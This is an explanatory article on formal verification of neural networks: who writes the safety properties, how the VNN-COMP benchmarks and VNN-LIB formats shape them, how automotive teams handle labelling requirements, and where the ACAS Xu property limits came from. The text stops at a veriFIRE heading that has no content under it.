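# Who defines the safety property a neural network is verified against, and how domain knowledge and judgement enter it

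## What is a safety property of a neural network, and which parts of it does a person choose?

Neural network verification develops methods for proving statements about what a trained neural network will output. A proof covers every input in a set, usually an infinite one, while testing covers only the inputs the network is run on. The field grew out of formal methods, which have long been used to prove statements about ordinary programs, and it has held a yearly contest of its tools since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on thirteen tools and 3,618 problems. Each problem consisted of a network, a time limit and a property to prove or refute. The people who proposed the problem wrote the property, or wrote a script that generated it. A tool takes the property as given, so any mistake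 in the property carries over into the proof.

### Networks, input sets and acceptable outputs

A trained network is a function, which *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines layer by layer. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple non-linear function such as $\max(0, x)$ to the results. The output of one layer is the input of the next, so the whole network computes some $f: \mathbb{R}^m \to \mathbb{R}^n$, from $m$ input numbers to $n$ output numbers. Training fixes the weights, and verification deals with the resulting function. One network in the 2026 contest classifies colour pictures of German traffic signs, 64 pixels by 64, so $m = 64 \times 64 \times 3 = 12{,}288$. It computes a score for each of 43 kinds of sign, so $n = 43$, and its answer is the sign with the highest score.

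A safety property (many papers say "specification") adds two sets to this function. The input set $X$ contains the inputs over which the property must hold. The acceptable output set $Y$ contains the outputs that the property allows. The property is then the statement that

$$\text{for every } x \in X,\quad f(x) \in Y.$$

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the same property with a precondition $P$ on the inputs and a postcondition $Q$ on the outputs: $\forall x: P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x))$. A verifier is a program that tries to prove this statement for a given network or to find a counterexample, an input in $X$ whose output falls outside $Y$. The analyst is whoever picks $X$ and $Y$.

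A toy example shows how much that choice matters. Suppose a pedestrian detector has one input, the contrast $x$ of an image on a scale from 0 to 1, and one output, the score $f(x) = 2x - 1$. A score of at least 0 counts as a detection. Every image considered here shows a pedestrian, so the acceptable outputs are all scores of at least 0.

One analyst takes contrasts from 0.6 to 1 as the input set. The score rises with contrast, so the worst case is $f(0.6) = 0.2$, and the property holds. Another analyst takes contrasts from 0.4 to 1 for the same network. The worst case is now $f(0.4) = -0.2$, and the property fails. It also fails if the first analyst keeps the range from 0.6 to 1 but changes the output requirement to a score of at least 0.5.

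Whether pedestrians at contrast 0.4 matter is a question about dusk, fog and the camera. Nothing in $f$ bears on it.

### Proved, refuted or undecided

Finding the worst case was easy because the function is one straight line. A real network's function bends in many places. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so every known method can take impractically long on some networks. Many verifiers therefore start from rough bounds and refine them.

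The toy detector is enough to show how this works. For contrasts of 0 and above, $2x - 1$ is also what a small network with two neurons computes:

$$f(x) = \max(0, 3x) - \max(0, x) - 1.$$

A verifier can bound each neuron separately over the input set from 0.6 to 1. The first neuron lies between 1.8 and 3 and the second between 0.6 and 1, so the lowest output these bounds permit is $1.8 - 1 - 1 = -0.2$. This negative bound doesn't prove the property, but it isn't a counterexample either, because no single contrast makes the first neuron smallest and the second largest. A verifier that stopped here would return "unknown". If it instead splits the input set at 0.7 and bounds each part separately, the lowest outputs the bounds permit are $1.8 - 0.7 - 1 = 0.1$ and $2.1 - 1 - 1 = 0.1$. Both are above 0, so the property holds on the whole set. The winning tool of the 2026 contest combines bounding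 and splitting in a far more refined form. On a large network, the number of parts can grow faster than the verifier can check them, and it runs out of time.

So verification can end in a proof, a counterexample, or neither. The contest awarded ten points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, deducted 150 for a wrong answer, and gave nothing for a timeout or "unknown". An "unknown" result is not evidence that the property holds or that it fails.

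Tools print "unsat" when they have proved a property and "sat" when they have found a counterexample, which looks backwards at first. The words come from constraint solving. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, set out the formal meaning of the language in which most verifiers take their queries: a query is satisfiable if some input makes all its assertions true, and unsatisfiable otherwise. To prove something about every input, the analyst has to describe a bad input and have the solver look for one. For the first analyst above, the query is

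$$0.6 \le x \le 1 \quad\text{and}\quad 2x - 1 < 0.$$

No number does both. The query is unsatisfiable, and so the property holds.

This reading depends on the query describing violations. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that with the earlier version of the language, the analyst had to negate the property by hand. An analyst who forgot, and asked for $2x - 1 \ge 0$ instead, would get "sat" with an example such as $x = 0.8$, which shows only that the detector would find one pedestrian. This reading also depends on the solver being sound, meaning that any answer it gives is right. One entrant in 2026, SobolBox, could report "unsat" based on sampled outputs, and its developer describes those results as "high-confidence but unsound".

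Allowing a tolerance at the edges of the input set also causes trouble. If the input set runs from 0.5 to 1, the toy property only just holds. A checker that allows input errors of 0.001 will then accept $x = 0.4995$, which has a score of $-0.001$, as a counterexample. Earlier rounds of the contest allowed a tolerance of this sort. Ladner and colleagues explain that relaxing the constraints changes the problem, so much that one tool could prove the original property, another could refute the relaxed one, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required a counterexample's input to satisfy the stated constraints exactly.

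### Why perception has no formula

For an ordinary program, the acceptable outputs can often be defined in one line. A sorting routine, for example, must return the same items in ascending order. Nobody has such a definition for whether an image contains a pedestrian. Bollig points out that anyone who could write down when a picture shows a dog would probably not need a neural network. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) likewise hold that specifying correct behaviour directly on the inputs is no easier than programming a solution to the task. Verifying a network requires a specification, but people train networks for exactly those tasks that they cannot specify.

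When a network's task is hard to specify, people can state a property for the whole system instead. Seshia, Desai and colleagues surveyed the properties researchers had used in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They judged it very hard, and perhaps impossible, to specify a task that mimics human perception, but they saw no such obstacle for the system around it. Their example is an automatic emergency brake that must keep the vehicle's distance to any object above some $\Delta$ whenever the vehicle is moving. That property is precise, although somebody still has to choose $\Delta$. However, it does not specify what the network must do. Members of the group had derived constraints on a network's inputs from system properties of this kind, but they describe those constraints as guidance on where to look for counterexamples, which is less than a specification of the network.

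Most work uses labelled examples in place of a formal definition. Nobody can define the set of all images that contain a pedestrian, but a data set may contain thousands of images in which a person has marked one. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the inputs a network receives in operation are a small part of all possible pixel patterns and in most cases have no precise mathematical definition, so analysts usually approximate them by small regions around the training inputs. The labels can also be wrong. Geng and colleagues show an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, that is labelled 7 but that their method classified as a 1. They take this as a sign that the data itself can be imperfect.

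### Local robustness, the usual substitute

Take one reference image $x_0$, allow small changes to it, and require that the classification stay the same. This is local robustness. In the classification form that Geng and colleagues use, it reads

$$\forall x':\ \|x' - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ f(x')_i > f(x')_j \ \text{ for every } j \ne i,$$

where $i$ is the class that the network gives to $x_0$. The expression $\|x' - x_0\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single input number, and the perturbation radius $\varepsilon$, which somebody has to pick, is the limit on it. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon = 1/255$, every pixel value may move up or down by one brightness level, all of them at once if need be.

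A robustness formula needs only an image and a number and does not mention pedestrians, so a script can generate thousands of such properties overnight. The input set is a box and the acceptable output set is a few linear inequalities, which suits verifiers well. Robustness also addresses a real fault in networks. Cordeiro and colleagues trace the interest in it to Szegedy and colleagues' finding that imperceptible pixel changes can alter the decisions of even very accurate networks.

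A network can satisfy this formula and still be wrong, because $i$ is the network's own output. If it classifies a stop sign as a priority sign, and does the same for every slightly altered copy, it satisfies the property at that image. An analyst who wants correctness has to replace $i$ with the human label.

Definitions of robustness also vary. Cordeiro and colleagues add a second constant, $\delta$. If the input moves by at most $\varepsilon$, the output may move by at most $\delta$. The two definitions can give different results. Around contrast 0.51, with $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the toy detector's score moves by no more than 0.04, which is within $\delta = 0.1$, but the score changes sign and the detector no longer reports the pedestrian.

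These regions also cover little of the input space. In the MNIST experiments of Geng and colleagues, neighbourhoods of training images could not be used to verify any of the test images. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) describes the approach as "simple but extremely overfitted". Closeness in pixel values is also a poor match for what people mean by similar pictures. Geng and colleagues ask whether an image and a crop of it should count as similar, a question the formula above does not address. Local robustness is probably popular as much because it is easy to write down as because of anything it establishes about safety.

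### Three kinds of property

Cordeiro and colleagues sort the properties in use into three categories. One category, geometric properties, concerns the shape of the data, not its meaning. It includes local robustness and local equivalence. Local equivalence requires two networks, such as a full network and a compressed one, to give similar outputs for the same input.

Their second category is hyperproperties, which require guarantees for any input, including inputs far from the data. The standard example is global robustness, which requires similar outputs for every pair of inputs that lie close together. Seshia and colleagues follow an older and somewhat different definition, in which a hyperproperty is one whose violation shows up only when two or more runs of the system are compared. An example is the rule that a loan network should treat an applicant at least as well as an otherwise identical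 applicant who earns less, since no single decision can break it. Global robustness is a hyperproperty under both definitions, but a requirement that every possible input produce a score below 100 is one only under the newer definition, because a single run can violate it.

Domain-specific properties depend on what a network's inputs and outputs represent. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its prototype uses neural networks that take in five measurements, such as the distance, angle and speed of an intruding aircraft, and choose among five pieces of advice. One property states that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the advice must not be "clear of conflict". Katz and colleagues also proved that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the intruder is sufficiently far away. Someone had to choose a number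 for "sufficiently far" before the verifier could start, and an engineer can argue about that number because it is a distance between two aircraft. The brightness of a single pixel has no comparable meaning, which is why properties of image networks are so often geometric, even though domain-specific properties come closer to what people mean by safe.

### What the analyst still has to decide

In all three categories, someone has made several decisions before the verifier runs. The 2026 contest problems illustrate this well, though their purpose was to challenge verifiers, not to certify anything.

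- The reference inputs. Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan, who proposed the traffic-sign problems, drew three test images at random for each of three networks. For another set of problems the proposers threw out every image for which an attack had found a counterexample and every image that a simple method could already verify. That is sensible in a contest. In a safety argument it would remove the known failures.
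- The kind of variation. Should single pixels change, or all of them, or the lighting, or the position of the sign? One set of problems ranges from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values.
- The size of the variation, which for local robustness is $\varepsilon$.
- The output classes. Of 62 classes in a Belgian collection of traffic signs only 23 had a counterpart among the 43 German ones, and of 58 Chinese classes only 15, so Eraşcu and Postovan relabelled the shared classes and dropped the rest. A sign that is missing from the list of classes cannot appear in any acceptable output set.
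- The errors to tolerate. "Not all misclassifications are equally important", as Seshia and colleagues put it, and an analyst may allow some classes to stand in for one another.
- The thresholds, such as the 0 in the toy detector. In a set of problems about power grids, the proposers adjusted both the size of the variation and the permitted violation of the grid's constraints by testing whether a standard attack could easily find a counterexample. Those numbers reflect the difficulty of the puzzle more than the needs of a grid.

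A person also chooses the arithmetic, though people seldom think of it as a choice. Many verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, while the deployed network rounds at every step. In the language that Roy and colleagues define, the analyst has to declare whether a query is about the real-number function or the network with rounding. An analyst who declares real numbers accepts that the result may not hold for the network as it runs.

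The verifier can't check any of these decisions. It only checks whether the network satisfies the property it is given. Checking that the property is the right one is usually called validation, and it needs other evidence, such as measurements from the camera at night, accident records, and the opinion of people who know the road. Seshia and colleagues open their survey by saying that verification is "most meaningful when performed with high-quality formal specifications".

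A property is mis-specified if it does not express the safety requirement behind it. The toy detector's property can be mis-specified in several ways. An input set of contrasts from 0.6 to 1 is too lenient if the car will meet pedestrians at contrast 0.4. A set from 0 to 1 is too strict, because at zero contrast the image is a uniform grey and no detector could find anyone in it. If most of the pedestrians the detector misses are half hidden behind parked cars, a property about contrast does not address the main cause of failure, whatever range the analyst chooses.

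An over-strict property is easier to notice than a lenient one because it tends to produce a counterexample. An engineer can look at the grey image and see that nobody needs the network to handle it. When the property is too lenient, the verifier returns "unsat" and the engineer has no image to check.

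## Who writes these properties in practice?

Most published properties come from people who build verifiers. The clearest evidence is the report on the yearly verification contest, which names the proposers of nearly every set of problems it describes. Companies that build perception systems publish much less about how they decide what to require, and outsiders know about it mainly from interviews.

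### Verification researchers

Anyone may propose problems for the VNN-COMP contest. Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, invited proposals in February and scheduled a vote on them for the end of May. According to the VNN-COMP website, a proposer supplies the networks, the properties and a way of generating problems from a random seed, and the teams that enter tools vote. According to Ladner and colleagues, a benchmark (the contest's word for a set of related problems) entered the main track if at least half of the teams voted for it, and a second track if at least one did. In 2026, 24 of the 30 benchmarks reached the main track.

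The report describes 23 of the 30 benchmarks. People who also entered a verifier that year proposed at least 13 of these. The team behind the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proposed seven, one of them jointly with researchers at Northeastern University. Only one of the 23 came from a company, Collins Aerospace.

That is not improper, but it affects which properties people write. Stanley Bak proposed a benchmark with 138 million network parameters to push tools towards larger networks. The team behind the tool CORA wanted to encourage speed. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties, 10,000 for each of six networks, and then picked 60 based on how long the tool took. For each network he chose two that it solved within ten seconds, two that took up to 100 seconds, three that took up to 1,000, and three on which it ran out of time. In a benchmark by James Ferlez, a script draws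 the output threshold at random. These are all reasonable ways to test verifiers, but none of them involves asking what a network needs to get right.

The table sorts the 23 by whether their properties test local robustness or a requirement from an application.

| What the property demands | Benchmarks | Problems | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer survives small changes to pixel values | 8 | 975 | traffic signs, CIFAR-100 |
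| The answer survives a change of viewpoint, shape or wording | 3 | 1,252 | camera movement, slanted digits, reworded sentences |
| The output meets a requirement from an application | 8 | 684 | ACAS Xu, power grids, wear of aircraft parts |
| The problem exists to test verifiers | 4 | 312 | logic puzzles encoded as networks |

Some form of robustness accounts for 11 of the 23 benchmarks and 69% of their problems, though a single benchmark of reworded sentences supplies 1,080 of those problems. Application requirements account for about a third of the benchmarks and a fifth of the problems. A few benchmarks could be classified differently. The Collins Aerospace benchmark is in the third row although some of its properties are local robustness, and one benchmark in the fourth row consists of older problems, some of them about images, that its proposers rewrote to be harder. If anything, the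 table understates the share of robustness.

The benchmark set also changes slowly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, described 22 benchmarks, all of which returned in 2026 with one new one, Kaulen's. The α,β-CROWN team had already carried two of its image benchmarks over from 2022, and the ten ACAS Xu properties are the original ones. Keeping the problems fixed makes it easier to compare tools from year to year, but it also means a property can stay in use for years without anyone asking again whether it was the right one.

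The application requirements are quite different from robustness to changes of up to ε in an image. The power-grid benchmark comes from researchers at Georgia Tech and Los Alamos National Laboratory, whose network predicts how to run a grid for a given demand. They check requirements that an electrical engineer would recognise, namely that the power at each node balances the flows in the lines that meet there, and that lines, generators and voltages stay within their limits.

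Collins Aerospace's network estimates the remaining useful life of a component, such as a bearing, from sensor readings. Some of its properties require the estimate to lie in an expected range when the readings lie in certain ranges. A maintenance engineer could judge whether these ranges are sensible.

Even so, domain knowledge determined only part of the power-grid properties. The researchers concede that their variations in demand do not exactly match physical laws. They took the constraints to check from engineering, but tuned the size of the permitted violations for difficulty.

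### What file formats and tools let an analyst state

An analyst who knows the requirement must still express it in a form that a verifier accepts. Three of the contest's benchmarks show what people do when a requirement doesn't fit such a form.

One benchmark concerns a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Its property compares the network's output with a formula in the network's inputs. The file format could not express this comparison, so the proposers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output. The constraints in a power-grid benchmark contain sines and cosines, which the format also lacks, so its proposers moved the calculation of the violations into the network. In a benchmark about database indexes, the original system is a tree of networks in which a first network chooses which of several others to run. Verifiers could not easily handle this choice, so the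 proposers trained one larger network to replace the tree. The first two workarounds preserve the requirement, but the third changes what is proved, because the network in the benchmark is no longer the system that a database would use.

VNN-LIB 1.0 is a text format that states a property as inequalities about a network's input and output numbers. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) complain in *The CAISAR Platform* that its files grow with the network and become hard for a person to write, let alone read and maintain. A robustness property for the traffic-sign network, which has 12,288 input numbers, needs a lower and an upper bound on each, making 24,576 inequalities before the first one about the output. At best, someone proofreads the script that generated such a file rather than the file itself.

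Version 1.0 also assumes one network, run once. That rules out some very natural requirements. For the toy pedestrian detector from the previous section, an engineer might want the score never to fall when the contrast rises:

$$x \le x' \ \Rightarrow\ f(x) \le f(x').$$

This compares two runs of the same network. Under the old version, an analyst had to merge two copies into a single network file and state the property about that. Roy and colleagues object that a verifier then can't reuse what it learns about one copy for the other, and that the merged file is not the file that runs in the product. In VNN-LIB 2.0, which they published in 2026, the analyst can declare the network twice, mark the copies as equal, and ask for a violation directly:

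$$x \le x' \quad\text{and}\quad f(x) > f(x').$$

The new version also supports networks with several inputs, such as an image together with data about it, and constraints on numbers computed partway through the network. The available operations are still comparisons, addition, subtraction, multiplication, "and" and "or". It still has no sine function and no way to directly express a concept like "pedestrian", which has to be written as bounds on pixel values and the position of a class in the output list.

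Few people have used the new possibilities so far. Every benchmark in the 2026 main track came in both the old and new versions of the format. Four benchmarks existed only in the new version, including adaptive cruise control and two variants of ACAS Xu, and they made up 200 of the 3,618 problems. All four ended up in the second track, where six of the thirteen tools scored. Teams may have voted for the files their tools could already read. If so, the format influences which properties people try to prove as well as which ones they can write.

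With CAISAR, a platform developed at the French research institute CEA List, the analyst instead writes in a richer language and the software produces the queries. A nine-line example from Alberti and colleagues loads two networks with five inputs each, lets the inputs range from 0 to 1, and requires the networks' first outputs to differ by at most 0.125. Another example loads a table of samples and states a property for every row. CAISAR then passes the queries to nine existing verifiers. If the verifiers don't support part of the specification, CAISAR edits the network so that it computes that part, much as the power-grid researchers did by hand.

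Alberti and colleagues also describe a problem caused by preprocessing. For most image networks, separate code rescales the pixel values before the network receives them, and a VNN-LIB file doesn't record this step. Suppose the code subtracts 0.5 from each pixel value and divides the result by 0.25. An analyst wants to cover brightness changes of up to 0.01 and writes 0.01 into the query. But the query applies to the rescaled values, where a change of 0.01 corresponds to a change of only 0.0025 in the image. The proof will be correct but will cover only a quarter of the intended range. Researchers use the term "embedding gap" for this mismatch between the requirement someone had in mind and the statement the tool checked.

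A better specification language makes it easier to write down a requirement that somebody already has. It helps less with images, because requirements on them can seldom be written as formulas. Alberti and colleagues say this difficulty is why the field has concentrated on local robustness.

### Perception teams in the car industry

In a company, the person who knows what the car must do rarely labels the pictures. Three interview studies from requirements engineering, the discipline of working out and recording what a system has to do, give some idea of who is involved.

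*Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) is based on seven group interviews with 19 experts from five companies that work on perception for automated driving. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn and colleagues, 2023) draws on group interviews in the Swedish car industry and a workshop. *RE for AI in Practice* (2025) is about the rules for labelling data and draws on 14 interviews at six companies.

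In the contest, one researcher can choose the images, the radius and the classes alone, but in the car industry the equivalent decisions are spread across half a dozen professions. One of Habibullah and colleagues' interviews, about vision systems, included a system architect, a product owner, a requirements engineer and a deep learning engineer. Heyn and colleagues looked for participants with experience in data science, machine learning, requirements and safety engineering. At a firm that specialises in labelling, the participants in *RE for AI in Practice* were an annotation expert, a perception expert and a quality expert, each with six to ten years of experience.

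The people who write these properties also work at different companies. Car manufacturers buy perception sensors and other key systems from tier-1 suppliers, which buy components and software from tier-2 suppliers. Before its main interviews, *RE for AI in Practice* piloted its questions with two industry partners, a tier-1 company that represented the requirements for annotations and a tier-2 company that represented the production of annotations. At least in this pairing, one firm sets the rules for labelling and another applies them, and neither is the car manufacturer.

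Participants in both Swedish studies were asked how requirements on a function relate to requirements on data and labels. "The car must brake for pedestrians" is a requirement on a function. Someone has to derive from it how reliably the detector must find people, then which streets, seasons and times of day the images must cover, and then what the annotators should mark. A different person may take each step, and if one step leaves something out, the next person has to guess. If the tier-1 company's rules don't cover a man pushing a bicycle, the first annotator to see one will decide whether he is a pedestrian, probably without knowing that this is a safety decision. Responsibility is easiest to lose at these handovers, because each party can reasonably believe that another has settled the matter.

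The Swedish researchers found participants through open calls, existing contacts and referrals, so companies that take requirements seriously are probably over-represented. Habibullah and colleagues refer to Heyn and colleagues for the analysis of data, annotation and business themes, which suggests that the two papers share interviews and shouldn't count as independent. All three studies asked about requirements and data rather than formal verification. They help identify who would supply the content of a safety property, but they don't measure how often car companies write one.

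### Annotators and dataset makers

Labelling rules matter to verification because the label usually becomes the acceptable output. Suppose a rule lets annotators skip anyone less than 25 pixels tall, which is reasonable when they have a million images to label. An image in which the only person is a distant child, 20 pixels tall, is then labelled "no pedestrian". An analyst who builds a local robustness property from that image and its label requires the network to answer "no pedestrian" for the image and every slightly altered copy of it.

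A network satisfies this property if it misses the child. If it detects her, the verifier returns the picture as a counterexample. The verifier works correctly in both cases, and the analyst may never have opened the image. Someone made the decision months earlier by writing a rule to save labelling time.

The contest has milder versions of this. Earlier work had mostly used film reviews, but Marco Casadio and his fellow proposers wanted sentences from settings where safety matters. They chose one data set about users who ask a chatbot whether it is human and another about medical questions. For the first, they cite European legislation that obliges chatbots to disclose that they are not human. They reduced each data set to two classes, positive and negative, to simplify verification. The property requires the network to classify every point in a certain region as positive. Whether a vague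 or joking question counts as asking "are you a robot?" depends on how people sorted the sentences, and the verifier receives only the resulting labels.

For object detection, somebody must also define what it means to find an object. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the contest's version, in which the property holds if at least one of the boxes the network draws still identifies the same object with a confidence above a preset threshold. An extra box around an object that isn't there does not violate the property, so a network that makes a car brake for nonexistent objects could pass. That may be acceptable in a benchmark, but it would need to be justified for a car on a motorway.

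### "Widely acknowledged and accepted"

In *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation*, Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli (2025) propose a method in which the analyst ranks errors by how tolerable they are. They grant that the ranking reflects the analyst's perspective. They write, without citing a source, that this subjectivity is "widely acknowledged and accepted" in the verification literature, where it is typically "grounded in domain knowledge" and fitted to the context of operation.

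Researchers partly acknowledge that these properties depend on the analyst's judgement. The power-grid team admits that its variations are unphysical, Casadio and colleagues explain why film reviews were a poor choice, and Roy and colleagues make analysts declare when they are ignoring rounding. Each of these acknowledgements concerns a particular simplification. Researchers much more rarely say in a benchmark description that someone else with the same knowledge might have written a different property. Alberti and colleagues see an urgent need for languages that can express a wider range of properties. They don't object to the analyst's judgement as such, but they are plainly unhappy with the properties it has produced.

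The claim about domain knowledge matters most for safety, but the contest gives it limited support. Eight of the 23 benchmarks include requirements from an application. Of the eight benchmarks about pixel changes, only those on traffic signs and object detection start from a task on which someone's safety depends. The others start from a feature of verifiers, such as their speed or the size of network they can handle, or reuse an earlier benchmark.

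Even when domain knowledge determines the kind of variation a property covers, it often doesn't determine the size. One benchmark tests whether an indoor robot still recognises objects when its camera moves, which is a question a roboticist would ask, but it covers only movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre. A real robot's camera is likely to move more than that, and larger movements were probably too hard to verify.

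Two points favour the statement. First, local robustness does rest on some knowledge, namely that a faint change in brightness doesn't turn one object into another. But this is equally true of traffic signs, tumours and cats, so it can't be what fits a property to its context of operation. Second, most industrial problems, unlike contest problems, aren't public. Alberti and colleagues mention industrial uses of CAISAR that they can't publish, and the properties there may be far better grounded. If so, that grounding is outside the literature the statement describes.

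Marzari and colleagues' own experiment is a fair example of the usual practice. They took a simulated robot that follows a person around a house, picked three dangerous situations from recorded runs, and decided how the robot should move in each. When the person walks towards the robot, for instance, it should back away in a straight line, though backing away slowly while turning is tolerable. They then set the speed limits that separate safe from tolerable and tolerable from unsafe. These judgements are sensible and specific to the situation, so they are domain knowledge of a kind. But in their account of the experiment, they don't base the limits on stopping distances, injury data or a robot standard, so a reader who thought the limits too generous would have nothing to check them against.

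## How does engineering knowledge become a formal property?

Two published cases give enough detail to trace the numbers in a property back to their sources. One is ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance system whose networks researchers have used to test verifiers since 2017. The other is veriFIRE, a project by the Israeli defence electronics company Elbit Systems and the Hebrew University to verify a wildfire detector.

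### ACAS Xu: from a lookup table to ten properties

ACAS Xu began as a lookup table. According to Katz and colleagues, its designers treated an encounter between two aircraft as a decision problem with uncertain measurements, and computed the advice that made a collision least likely without too many unnecessary alerts. The table needs more than two gigabytes of memory, which is a problem for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained neural networks that imitate it and fit into three megabytes.

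There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice (five possibilities) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds). Each network takes five inputs, which are the distance to the intruder in feet, the intruder's direction and heading (both in radians, relative to the aircraft's own heading), and the speeds of both aircraft in feet per second. It computes a score for "clear of conflict", for a weak turn left or right (1.5 degrees per second) and for a strong turn left or right (3 degrees per second). The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

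The people who wrote properties for these networks knew the system and could compare the networks' outputs with the original table. Cordeiro and colleagues credit the properties to the engineers who designed the collision avoidance software, though they count nine properties where Katz and colleagues list ten. Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, who wrote *Reluplex* with three others, had earlier worked on compressing the table into a network.

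Katz and colleagues introduce the properties with a picture of a head-on encounter seen from above, in which the colour of each point shows the best advice if the intruder is there. An engineer expects large patches of a single colour. But the picture comes from a finite number of samples, and there could be wrong advice between them. So they set out to prove that the networks advise no unnecessary turns, give no stray advice inside a patch, and advise no strong turns while there is plenty of time left. None of the ten properties concerns a whole encounter, in which the aircraft turns and the network then gives new advice.

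Under Property 1, the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 if the intruder is distant and much slower than the aircraft. Under Property 3, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. The table gives each property's input set as Katz and colleagues print it and in the rescaled units that the networks receive. The rescaled values come from CAISAR's *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*.

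| Measurement | Property 1 | Rescaled | Property 3 | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (ft) | at least 55,947.691 | 0.6 | 1,500 to 1,800 | −0.3035 to −0.2986 |
| Direction of intruder (rad) | any | any | −0.06 to 0.06 | −0.0095 to 0.0095 |
| Heading of intruder (rad) | any | any | at least 3.10 | 0.4934 |
| Own speed (ft/s) | at least 1,145 | 0.45 | at least 980 | 0.3 |
| Intruder's speed (ft/s) | at most 60 | −0.45 | at least 960 | 0.3 |

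Property 3 formalizes "directly ahead" as within 0.06 radians, or 3.4 degrees, of the aircraft's own heading. At 1,800 feet, that is up to 108 feet to either side. It formalizes "moving towards" as a heading within 2.4 degrees of the exact opposite direction, at high speed. The two aircraft approach each other at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn would move the aircraft about 22 feet sideways. "Clear of conflict" would be bad advice there if the two are at the same altitude. But good advice is much more useful five or ten seconds earlier, when the intruder is still 10,000 or 20,000 feet away, and property 3 does not cover those distances.

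The heading limit also covers only half of the head-on encounters. Angles run from −π to π, and both ends mean the exact opposite direction. An intruder one degree off that direction has a heading of 3.124 on one side, which is in the input set, and −3.124 on the other, which isn't. Even if the two cases are mirror images, ordinary training doesn't guarantee that a network treats them alike.

### Where the limits came from

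Katz and colleagues print every limit with its unit, which is more than many papers do, but they give no reason for any of them. The odd figure of 55,947.691 feet is a clue, though. The rescaling subtracts an average from each measurement and divides by the width of its range. The tutorial for Vehicle, a language for writing properties, gives both constants for distance, and with them the limit becomes

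$$\frac{55{,}947.691 - 19{,}791.091}{60{,}261} = 0.6.$$

The limit of 55,947.691 feet is exactly 0.6 on the network's rescaled axis. Someone probably picked 0.6 because it lies near the top of that scale and then converted it to feet, rather than arriving at the distance by studying aircraft. The speed limits of both properties are also round numbers when rescaled, but the distance and angle limits of property 3 are round only in feet and radians. Whoever wrote property 3 therefore seems to have chosen the distance limits in feet and the speed limits on the network's scale.

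Similar words also stand for different numbers. "Distant" means 55,948 feet in property 1, "far away" means 36,000 feet in property 10, and "sufficiently far away" means 12,000 feet in property 6. A "near" intruder is 250 to 400 feet away in property 5, while a "nearby" one is 2,000 to 7,000 feet away in property 9. There may be good reasons for this, since the properties also differ in speeds, directions and previous advice, but a reader who isn't given the reasons can't tell whether the differences are deliberate. Property 6 also extends to 62,000 feet, although the distances for these networks end at 60,760 feet according to MathWorks, which makes MATLAB.

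Property 7 needs the fewest such choices. The network must never advise a strong turn when the vertical separation is large, whatever the distance, directions and speeds. It is also the only one of the ten properties for which Katz and colleagues got no result, which they attribute to the large input set and the particular network. Some of the narrow limits in the other properties may therefore reflect what a verifier could handle in 2017. This is a guess, but it would explain why a property about head-on encounters covers a band only 300 feet wide.

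The limits may still be sound. The engineers may have taken them from the lookup table, choosing regions where the right advice was beyond dispute. But a reviewer would have to ask them why property 3 starts at 1,500 feet.

### What happened to the properties when others copied them

Tool developers have since copied the ACAS Xu properties into tutorials and contest files, and some of the copies differ from the original. Vehicle labels the distances as metres and the speeds as metres per second, instead of feet and feet per second. The labels are comments, so they don't affect the proof, but they would mislead an engineer reviewing the file, because 1,500 metres is more than three times 1,500 feet.

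A second difference does affect the proof, and it is another example of the embedding gap that the tutorial explains. Vehicle's code divides the aircraft's own speed by 1,200, but the rescaled limits in the table fit only a divisor of 1,100. That divisor matches the width of the range MathWorks gives for this speed, 100 to 1,200 feet per second. With the larger divisor, a property written for speeds of 980 to 1,200 feet per second is checked on the network for speeds of roughly 953 to 1,154. A proof would then leave out the fastest aircraft, although the text of the property includes them.

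Property 4 concerns an intruder that is directly ahead and flying away more slowly than the ownship. Katz and colleagues give the intruder's speed as 700 to 800 feet per second, but the table in MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* gives it as 0 to 400.

Copying the properties also removed a restriction on which networks they apply to. Katz and colleagues tested property 3 on 42 of the 45 networks, proved it for all 42, and didn't say why they left out the other three. Those three cover cases where the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft had 60, 80 or 100 seconds until they lost vertical separation. According to MathWorks, the VNN-COMP contest applies the property to all 45 networks, and the property fails on exactly those three. Vehicle's counterexample for beginners comes from one of them.

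These three networks are probably not dangerous in this situation. The two aircraft pass each other within a second and won't be at the same altitude for at least another minute, so "clear of conflict" is a defensible answer. If the engineers left the networks out for that reason, the list of networks contained domain knowledge that is missing from the copies. However, the same argument applies when 5 or 40 seconds remain, and the networks for those times never gave this answer. The engineers may instead have left the three out because the property had failed on them. How much to trust the 42 proofs depends heavily on which explanation is right, and the paper doesn't settle that.

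### veriFIRE: a requirement from clients

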